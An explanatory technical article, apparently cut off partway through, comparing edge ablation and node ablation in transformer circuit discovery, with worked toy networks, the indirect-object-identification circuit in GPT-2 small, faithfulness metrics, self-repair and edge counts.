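# Edge ablation and node ablation in circuit discovery: cost, granularity and what each reveals about a model

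## What does it mean to ablate a node or an edge?

Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations a person can follow. The basic experiment is an ablation, in which a researcher replaces an intermediate value inside the network with one that lacks the information of interest, runs the rest of the computation, and measures how the output changes. A large change is evidence that the network used the original value for the behaviour, while a small change is weaker evidence that it did not, because another part of the network may have compensated.

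Researchers can draw a network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. Ablating a node means replacing a component's output everywhere, while ablating an edge means replacing it only where it enters one other component. Both are possible in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, because its components pass information to each other by addition.

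### The residual stream, drawn two ways

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which much of the early circuit work studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. A final matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities for the next token.

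No component overwrites the vector. Each one computes an output and adds it to a running total, the residual stream. A survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, writes the update in layer $l$ as two additions:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The residual stream does no processing and, at any depth, is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also showed that an attention block's output is a sum over its heads, so each head can be treated as a separate term.

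This allows two drawings of the same model. One shows the stream as a single line, with heads and MLP blocks branching off and adding their results back. The other leaves the stream out and draws an arrow from every component to every later one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the second drawing the "factorised" view. If $z_u$ is the output of component $u$, then the input of component $v$ is

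$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u$$

The embedding counts as the first $u$, and the final logits as a last component with its own sum. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none takes another's output as input. These equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters each component in real transformers. The factorised graph still holds if we treat the rescaling as the first step inside $v$.

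An edge from $u$ to $v$ is the term $z_u$ in the sum for $v$. Ordinary transformer code keeps one running total rather than individual terms for each pair, so a researcher who wants to alter an edge has to separate its term from the total.

### Cutting the node, cutting the edge

Let $\tilde z_u$ be the replacement value. Node ablation puts $\tilde z_u$ in place of $z_u$ in every later sum. Edge ablation does so in the sum for $v$ only:

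$$x_v' = x_v - z_u + \tilde z_u$$

All other components still receive the original $z_u$. Component $v$ then computes a new output from its altered input, and everything downstream of $v$ runs again with that output. An edge ablation therefore directly changes only one component's input, but its effects can spread through the rest of the model.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-layer network that is small enough to work through by hand, with the output $f_1(f_0(x)+x) + f_0(x) + x$. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The replacement for the output of $f_0$ is then 0.

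| Intervention | Input of $f_1$ | Output of $f_1$ | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 |
| Ablate the edge $f_0 \to f_1$ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Ablate the edge $f_0 \to$ output | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 |
| Ablate the node $f_0$ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |

Ablating both edges at once gives the same result as the last row, and this holds in general. Suppose a researcher ablates every edge that leaves $u$, with the same replacement on each. The first component after $u$ has $\tilde z_u$ in its sum, just as under node ablation, so its output is the same too. The next component receives the same replacement and the same recomputed output from its predecessor, so its output also matches, and so on up to the logits. Node ablation is therefore the special case of edge ablation in which all of a component's outgoing edges are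 ablated with the same replacement. Node ablation can't reproduce every edge ablation, since no combination of corrupted nodes in this network produces a 4 or a 10.

A path is a chain of edges from the model's input to its output. The network above has four of them, one for each place where $x$ appears when one writes the function out in full:

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Corrupting only $x_3$ corrupts the path through both functions and leaves the other three paths clean. Here, this has the same effect as ablating the edge $f_0 \to f_1$, because the edge lies on only one path. In a deeper model an edge lies on many paths, and ablating it changes them all. Separating the paths requires copying components until each path has its own set, which gives a third drawing, the "treeified" one. Miller and colleagues leave this version out of their experiments because the number of paths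 grows exponentially with the number of layers.

A circuit is a subset of the nodes or edges that supposedly produces the behaviour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it by its performance: a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They add that what one finds depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success. To run a circuit $C$ made of edges, one gives each component the input

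$$x_v = \sum_{(u \to v) \in C} z_u + \sum_{(u \to v) \notin C} \tilde z_u$$

In the first sum, $z_u$ is the output that $u$ computes during this run. It may differ from $u$'s output in the intact model, because the input to $u$ may also contain replaced terms.

### The running example, and what to put in place of a value

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the names with three unrelated ones: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one of the first two names as the answer. On clean prompts, GPT-2 small ranks the right name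 above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced influence backwards from the logits and found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task.

Consider a head whose output at the last position carries the name "Mary". The simplest way to ablate it is to replace that output with a vector of zeros. But zero is an arbitrary point, and later components may depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues also found the results of zero ablation noisy. Another option is to add random noise to the prompt's embeddings and use the resulting activations. Both methods can push the model far from its normal states.

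Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average output over many prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over corrupted prompts built on the same sentence template, which removes information about which name the head is outputting but keeps the information that it is outputting a name. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one corrupted prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing an argument that averages, like zeros, can take the model too far from activations that could occur, whereas a resampled value is one that the component produces on some input. A mixture of activations from two prompts may still be an unusual state for the model as a whole.

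The choice of replacement value can determine whether an edge belongs to the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the correct circuit is known. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". The edge from the input to its one working attention head matters only because it carries token positions. These are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so resampling the edge doesn't change the output, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Replacing the edge's value with zeros removes the positions, so the edge must be included.

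On their reading, the ablation partly defines the task, which seems right. For IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation has to include the part that makes the model output a name at all, while one found with mean ablation needs only the part that selects which name. The corrupted prompt also helps define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the corrupted prompt swaps one name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

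### Removing the circuit, or removing everything else

Makou and colleagues describe the procedure for a single component as three runs of the model: a clean run that stores all activations, a run on the corrupted prompt, and a run in which one activation comes from the other prompt. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. "Denoising" puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

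Testing a whole circuit also requires choosing which side of the graph to alter. On a clean prompt, one can ablate the circuit and expect the behaviour to collapse, or ablate everything outside it and expect the behaviour to survive. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the right answer. The model still works after ablating everything outside the first circuit, but it also works after ablating only the first circuit. The first circuit is therefore sufficient but not the whole mechanism.

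A researcher can also start from the corrupted prompt and restore clean values inside the circuit. But restoring whole nodes also sends their clean outputs along edges outside the circuit. Keeping the clean prompt and corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this, so the information that distinguishes the two prompts can reach the output only through the circuit.

### Scoring a circuit

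Faithfulness is how closely the model restricted to the circuit reproduces the full model. For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Miller and colleagues express it as a percentage:

$$\text{logit difference recovered} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100$$

GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56. The circuit of Wang and colleagues scored 0.46 lower, at 3.10, or 87% of the full model's value. This percentage varies considerably when other researchers change the details of the test. It can exceed 100% if the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and it can also be negative.

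A score of 0% on this scale means that the circuit has no preference between the names. Many later studies instead set zero at the score of the model with everything ablated, written $m(\varnothing)$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model $M$ scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1. The first formula gives 75% and the second 67%. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, the fully ablated model may score −4, and the second formula then gives 88% for a circuit that still scores 3. Mueller and colleagues use the second formula, as does *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which adds a completeness score measured by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

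Averaging scores across prompts can hide a circuit's errors. If the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts, and a circuit scores 2 on one and 6 on the other, both average 4 and the circuit appears to recover 100% of the model's score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this with "proportion explained", which measures the distance between circuit and model on each prompt before averaging, then divides by the distance caused by corrupting the whole input. In the example, the average distance is 2. If corrupting the whole input moves the score by 4, the circuit leaves half of that change unexplained, so it explains 50%.

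Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full probability distributions over the next token. With $P$ for the model and $Q$ for the circuit,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is 0 when the two agree everywhere and grows as they separate. Conmy and colleagues use it as the default score in their search algorithm. It can rank circuits differently from the logit difference. Let the model give 50% to "Mary", 10% to "John" and 40% to all other tokens, lumped together as one. A circuit that gives 40%, 20% and 40% has a KL divergence of only 0.04, yet it recovers just 43% of the logit difference (the difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two names, which has dropped from 5 to 2). A second circuit gives 5%, 1% and 94%. The ratio is still 5, so it recovers 100%, but its KL divergence is 1.04. The second circuit has kept the preference for Mary over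 John and lost most of the tendency to produce either name.

### Six choices behind one word

Miller and colleagues define an ablation by six choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. Two of the seven appear below: Wang and colleagues' test of their IOI circuit, and ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues, test of the IOI circuit | Conmy and colleagues, ACDC |
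|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity of the graph | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole branches from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, resample | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | Specific | All |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run | Corrupt a clean run |
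| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Granularity determines what counts as one node, while the second row specifies whether a node's connections are ablated all at once or one by one. A study can therefore use very fine nodes without ablating individual edges. Nodes can even be smaller than an attention head. *APP* (2025), which presents a faster form of path patching, lists single query, key and value activations among the possible nodes.

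Queries, keys and values matter for edges as well, because an attention head computes all three from its input, with a query vector at the current position and a key and a value vector at each position it can attend to. The match between the query and the keys sets how much weight each position gets, and the head outputs a weighted mixture of the values. An earlier component can thus change where a head attends, through the query or the keys, or what it moves, through the values. Elhage and colleagues treat these as three kinds of composition between heads. In the factorised graph, the head has three input sums instead of one. The sums are identical in an ordinary run, but an edge ablation can replace $z_u$ in the query sum and leave the other two unchanged. Describing the IOI circuit requires this distinction because one group of heads acts on another through the second group's queries.

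### Overlapping names

Terminology varies between papers. "Activation patching" usually means node ablation with a value from another prompt, which some authors call node patching, causal tracing or an interchange intervention. Mueller and colleagues note that "activation patching" also covers interventions with zeros or noise, and that "resampling ablation" is the narrower name. "Edge patching" is edge ablation, normally with a resampled value.

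"Path patching" has at least two meanings. Wang and colleagues coined the term for replacing a head's output along its direct routes to a chosen set of later components, which amounts to resample ablation of edges. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths from input to output. *Observable Propagation* (2023) defines path patching first for a single edge and then for longer paths.

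The earlier usage can also mislead because Wang and colleagues treated only attention heads as nodes, so a "direct" route from one head to another could pass through any MLP block in between. On a graph where MLP blocks are also nodes, that connection includes both the edge between the two heads and every path from the first to the second through MLP blocks.

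## What does an edge ablation show that a node ablation cannot?

Edge ablation measures what one of a component's connections contributes while its other connections keep their clean values, whereas node ablation measures only the component's combined effect on the output through all routes. The results can differ in size and even in sign, because one route may cancel another or compensate when another is ablated.

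### Total effects and effects along a route

The distinction comes from causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of a cause's influence passes through intermediate variables. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk by one route and lower it by another. A trial that compares women who take the pill with women who don't measures the total effect, which depends on how likely those women were to become pregnant. The direct effect leaves out the route through pregnancy. Pearl considers it more useful for scientific explanation because it carries over from one population to another.

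To measure a direct effect, one changes the cause and holds each intermediate variable at the value it would have had without the change. With a patient, this would mean testing the same person both treated and untreated. With a neural network it is easy, since a researcher can run two prompts and store every activation. Indirect effects are harder to define, because holding variables fixed can't block a direct connection from cause to outcome. Pearl's solution is to change what each variable receives, which he describes as "path switching, instead of variable fixing". For a chosen set of edges $g$, each variable $i$ computes

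$$f_i^*(pa_i) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar g)\big)$$

where $pa_i(g)$ are the inputs that arrive along chosen edges and $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ are its other inputs, held at their values in a reference situation. If the reference situation is the corrupted prompt, this is the rule for running a circuit made of edges.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) studies gender bias in transformers, with individual neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. If the prompt is "The nurse said that", replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the continuation from "she" to "he". A researcher can measure how much of this change passes through one head by keeping the original prompt and giving that head the output it would have had with "man". This is a resample ablation of a node, and it doesn't separate the routes by which the head's output reaches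 the prediction.

The same measurement can be described as the indirect effect of the prompt through the head or as the total effect of the head on the output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the second description. It defines the direct effect of a component as the change in the output when all later components keep their clean values, so only the edge from the component to the logits carries the change. Below, "total" and "direct" have these component-level meanings.

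### Three small networks

A component $a$ has two outgoing edges, one to a later component $b$ and one to an output $y$, which also takes input from $b$. The clean value of $a$ is 1 and its replacement is 0. The table gives the output after each ablation, with the effect (clean output minus ablated output) in brackets.

| Network | Clean output | Cut $a \to y$ | Cut $a \to b$ | Ablate node $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
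| Opposed routes: $y = 2a + b$, $b = -1.5a$ | 0.5 | −1.5 (2) | 2 (−1.5) | 0 (0.5) |
| Compensation: $y = a + b$, $b = \max(0, 1-a)$ | 1 | 0 (1) | 2 (−1) | 1 (0) |
| Joint requirement: $y = \max(0, a+b-1)$, $b = a$ | 1 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |

The network with opposed routes has the same structure as the pill example. The node effect of $a$ is only 0.5, so a search that ranks components by total effect would place $a$ below a component with a single route whose effect is 0.6, even though the effects of both of $a$'s edges are much larger in magnitude. If $b$ were $-2a$, the node effect would be 0.

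In the compensation network, $b$ contributes nothing on the clean prompt but replaces $a$'s contribution when $a$ is ablated, so the output stays at 1. This could suggest that $a$ is irrelevant. Cutting only $a \to y$ drops the output to 0, because $b$ still receives the clean value of $a$ and stays at 0. So $a$ supplied all of the output on this prompt. Cutting only $a \to b$ switches $b$ on while $a$ is still contributing, and the output rises to 2. The intact network never outputs 2, since its output is 1 for every $a$ between 0 and 1. An edge ablation can therefore show how a computation works by producing behavior that the intact model never would.

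The network with a joint requirement needs both routes, so ablating either edge has an effect of 1, the same as ablating the node. The edge effects sum to 2, which is more than the clean output, so they aren't shares of the node effect. Attention heads have a similar dependence, because corrupting either the query or the key can spoil the match between them.

Edge effects add up to the node effect when the routes meet in a plain sum. The compensation network meets this condition even though $b$ itself is nonlinear. In the general case one has to take the cuts in order. Writing $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ for the corrupted values,

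$$y(a,b) - y(\tilde a, \tilde b) = \big[y(a,b) - y(\tilde a, b)\big] + \big[y(\tilde a, b) - y(\tilde a, \tilde b)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of cutting $a \to y$ in the clean run, and the second is the effect of then cutting $a \to b$ as well. With a joint requirement, the first cut brings the output to 0, so the second changes nothing. Pearl proves the corresponding result that the total effect of a change is its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

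In a transformer, routes that meet in the final residual stream combine almost additively, apart from the final normalisation, but routes that meet inside an attention head or an MLP block may combine non-additively.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues built their account of indirect object identification from effects along particular routes. They started at the logits, looked for the heads that affected them directly, then looked for the heads that affected those heads, and so on towards the input. At each stage they chose a sending head and a set of receivers, and ran path patching as follows:

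1. Run the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Freeze all other heads at their clean outputs, but let the MLP blocks and layer normalisation recompute.
3. Record the queries, keys, values or final residual stream that the receivers would have had in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with only those recorded values inserted, and let everything after the receivers recompute.

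Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through one of them. The logit difference in the last run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, then measures how much the connection from sender to receivers matters.

With the logits as receiver, only a few heads in the late layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) sharply lowered the logit difference. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", these heads attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, which means that these two normally lower the logits of the names they attend to.

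Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The name movers' values appeared to just copy the input, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that the keys there probably contain little about the task. The researchers therefore patched each earlier head's connection to the name movers' queries. Patching four of the heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, caused a significant drop. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

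The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for heads that alter the values read there, and found four. Two attend back to the first "John" and detect the repetition. The other two are induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. Wang and colleagues then traced the keys of the induction heads back to heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token. The resulting account is a short algorithm in which the model detects the repeated name, directs the name movers' attention away from it and copies the name that remains.

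Node ablation could have shown that most of these heads matter, but not how they affect the output. If ablating a head that detects repetition lowers the logit difference, the head might write a name to the output itself, change what a name mover copies, or act through the S-inhibition heads. Path patching distinguishes these possibilities and also shows whether the connection runs through queries, keys or values. It doesn't show what a head computes, so Wang and colleagues relied on attention patterns and the heads' weights for that. They found, for example, that a name mover's weights place the name it reads among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

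They also went back to patching whole nodes to find out what information the S-inhibition heads send. They took these heads' outputs from prompts in which the position of the first "John", the identity of the repeated name, or both had changed. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each variable is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is unrelated. The heads thus mainly pass on where the repeated name stood, and to a lesser extent which name it was. Whole nodes were the right choice for this experiment, because the later name-copying heads influence each other and freezing them would have hidden those interactions.

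### From one connection to a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized path patching into a way to test hypotheses. A researcher chooses any set of paths from input to output that they hypothesize are important, corrupts all the others and measures how much the output changes. This can test a complete explanation in one experiment, whereas Wang and colleagues had used path patching to examine one stage of a circuit at a time.

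Their study of induction heads illustrates what such a hypothesis can express. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, and the model predicts B. The standard account has two steps. A previous-token head at the position of B records that A came before it. An induction head at the second A then looks for a position with that record and copies the token there. In terms of paths, this makes three claims about the induction head:

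- its value input depends only on the token at the position it reads from;
- its query input depends only on the current token;
- its key input depends only on the previous-token head.

A list of important nodes can't express this, because the previous-token head belongs in the key input and not in the other two.

The researchers tested the textbook account of induction heads on a two-layer, attention-only transformer. They scored it by proportion explained, where 0% is the result of corrupting every path through those heads. The claim about values scored 64.1%, the claim about queries 48.7% and the claim about keys 53.3%. All three together scored only 28.2%, so the account left out most of what the heads were doing.

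The researchers used the failures to decide which paths to add. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current position and pass on a transformed copy of the token there. Including those paths, and limiting the key path to the token at its own position and the one before it, raised the combined score to 48.6%. Letting the queries and keys match on as many as three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. The researchers then found that one of the two induction heads also repeats earlier tokens regardless of what came before them. Adding the paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%, leaving about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

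Even the score for a single edge combines all the paths that run through it. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, a method for isolating path effects, pass the change along one path only. If $\Delta m_a$ is the change in what component $a$ sends, the next component on the path sends a change of

$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

and only the component after it on the path receives this change. All others keep their clean inputs. The number of paths is far too large to test them all, so the search works backwards from the logits and extends only partial paths with a large enough effect.

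On the IOI task, this method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger number of possible edges. Another reason may be that connections between heads in the reference circuit can run through MLP blocks. Whatever the cause, two methods can find nearly the same components of a mechanism but different connections between them.

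### Backup heads and self-repair

After finding the three name mover heads, Wang and colleagues ablated them all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on the logits. When the researchers repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated, other heads now had large direct effects, and they selected eight of these as "backup name mover heads". The negative contribution of the two heads that normally write against the answer also shrank, and that of one of them, head 10.7, became positive.

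This is the same pattern as in the compensation network, at a larger scale. Path patching froze the other heads, which showed that the name movers supply much of the answer in the intact model. Ablating the name movers as nodes let the later heads recompute their outputs, and performance dropped only slightly. That small drop alone would make the name movers look dispensable, while path patching alone would miss the backup heads because they contribute little in the intact model.

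However, the ablation can't have changed the outputs of two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as the earliest name movers, and heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs. They probably qualified as backups because the researchers chose backups by their effect after the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token with its total effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also disturbs the layers that depend on it.

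This happened because later layers compensated for the ablated one. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, which they call the "Hydra effect". Late MLP blocks also responded. In the intact model, these blocks often lower the logit of the token that the attention layers promote, and they lowered it less when an attention layer stopped promoting that token. The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 1 logit would appear to contribute only about 0.3 under node ablation.

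Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness. The model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the question to single heads and ordinary text. They define

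$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many late-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that a fixed correction factor for node effects would not work. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head.

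Some self-repair involves no later head or MLP block at all. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that depends on its length. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, which gives a smaller scale $S'$ and enlarges everything that is left. For a head with nothing else after it, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

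Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

This part of self-repair also affects edge ablation. If a researcher cuts the edge from a head to the logits and lets the final normalisation recompute, the rescaling will mask some of the loss. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by fixing the scale at its clean value when they measure direct effects. The replacement value also matters. Among the tokens where one head in a small model contributed most, the remaining logits grew on about 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

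Self-repair is a problem for automated searches that rank components by total effect, because the ranking partly reflects how well the rest of the model can compensate. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether credit for an answer should go to the layer that produced it in the intact network or to the parts that would have produced it without that layer. Edge effects better show what happened on a given prompt, but they don't identify the components that would have compensated.

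### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Cutting edges exposes a backup that responds to a loss, but not one that is active all along. Suppose the output is $b = \max(a, c)$, and both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Cutting the edge $a \to b$ or ablating the node $a$ has no effect, because $c$ still supplies a 1. The same is true of $c$, because $a$ still supplies a 1. A search that removes one edge or node at a time will therefore miss the role of both inputs. Restoring $a$ alone on the corrupted prompt, however, raises the output from 0 to 1.

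Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort such cases into three types of logic gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each contributes separately. With two inputs that go from 1 to 0, the effects on the output are:

| Gate | Example | Cut one input | Cut both | Restore one in the corrupted run |
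|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\min(a, c)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | $\max(a, c)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | $a + c$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Corrupting a clean run (noising) reveals AND and ADDER gates, while restoring clean values in a corrupted run (denoising) reveals OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues run a circuit search in both directions and assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

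They checked the classification in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing a single edge changed little, and for ADDER gates, the second removal added clearly to the effect of the first. The pattern appeared with three different search algorithms. The sorting rule guarantees some of this agreement, since an edge that only denoising finds by definition had little effect when cut. The comparison between one and two removals is stronger evidence because the rule doesn't guarantee its result.

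The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search returns a much larger circuit than the denoising search, many ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the two circuits about the same size. They report that OR gates typically join backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often join routes with different functions that the task requires together.

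In the example of Wang and colleagues, two parallel circuits form an OR gate because either is enough for the right answer. A search that favours small circuits will keep one input of each such gate and drop the others, and which one it keeps may be arbitrary.

One response is to ablate whole paths. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill Path* that ablating single nodes or edges loses the causal dependencies between connected components. They split the output of an MLP block into a part that depends on the attention output, a part that depends on the rest of the stream, and a "compensation" term for the remainder. Paths through the first two parts can then be removed without disturbing each other. But the split moves any joint dependence on both inputs into the compensation term. In the joint-requirement network, the function is $\max(0, z - 1)$ and the two inputs are 1 each. Either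 input alone gives 0, so the compensation term is the entire output, and the skill paths don't run through that term.

### When to ablate the whole node

Node ablation is the better test of whether a behaviour survives without a component. In the compensation network the behaviour does survive, which matches the node effect of 0, whereas someone relying on the edge effect of 1 would wrongly expect a loss. A researcher who wants to delete a head to make a model smaller, or disable one that takes part in unwanted behaviour, needs the total effect, because later components will respond to the deletion. Pearl makes the same choice for a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin that may itself affect the disease. Whether the drug benefits the population depends on its total effect, including any effect of the aspirin people usually take with it.

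Miller and colleagues warn that node ablation changes many causal pathways and can therefore have unintended side effects. This is a drawback for isolating one mechanism, but not for predicting the result of removing a node, which includes those side effects.

Ablating nodes one at a time reveals little about the effect of ablating several together. GPT-2 small still did the IOI task well when Wang and colleagues ablated any single MLP block after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they ablated all of those blocks together.

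They also used group ablations to test whether their circuit was complete. The procedure removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the logit differences that remain. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two logit differences should be close for any set. The two were close for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

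A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that write against the answer, scored better on faithfulness than the 26-head circuit. Run on its own, it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. But random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete, because the full model kept working after removals that made the small circuit fail.

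## Why does testing edges one by one become expensive?

Testing each edge requires a separate run of the model, and a model has far more edges than nodes. GPT-2 small has a total of 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, but the graph researchers usually draw of it has 32,491 edges. Testing every edge once therefore takes about 200 times as many runs as testing every node once. The gap widens in larger models because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

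### Counting the edges

In the factorised graph, each component has an incoming edge from the embedding and from every component that runs before it. The count is simplest for Pythia, a family of open language models, because the heads and the MLP block of a Pythia layer run in parallel and don't read each other's outputs. With $H$ heads, a layer has $H+1$ components. If we number the layers from 0, a component in layer $l$ can receive from the embedding and from the $(H+1)l$ components in earlier layers. The logits receive from the embedding and from every component. With $L$ layers, the number of edges is

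$$E = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(H+1)\big(1+(H+1)l\big) + 1 + (H+1)L$$

Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 11,310 + 157 = 11,467 edges. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives 80,172 + 409 = 80,581 edges.

GPT-2 small also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but its MLP blocks run after the heads of the same layer and read their outputs. Researchers also tend to give each head separate query, key and value inputs, so that every sender has three edges to the head instead of one. The count then has three parts:

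- edges into heads: $\sum_{l=0}^{11} 12 \times 3 \times (1+13l) = 31{,}320$;
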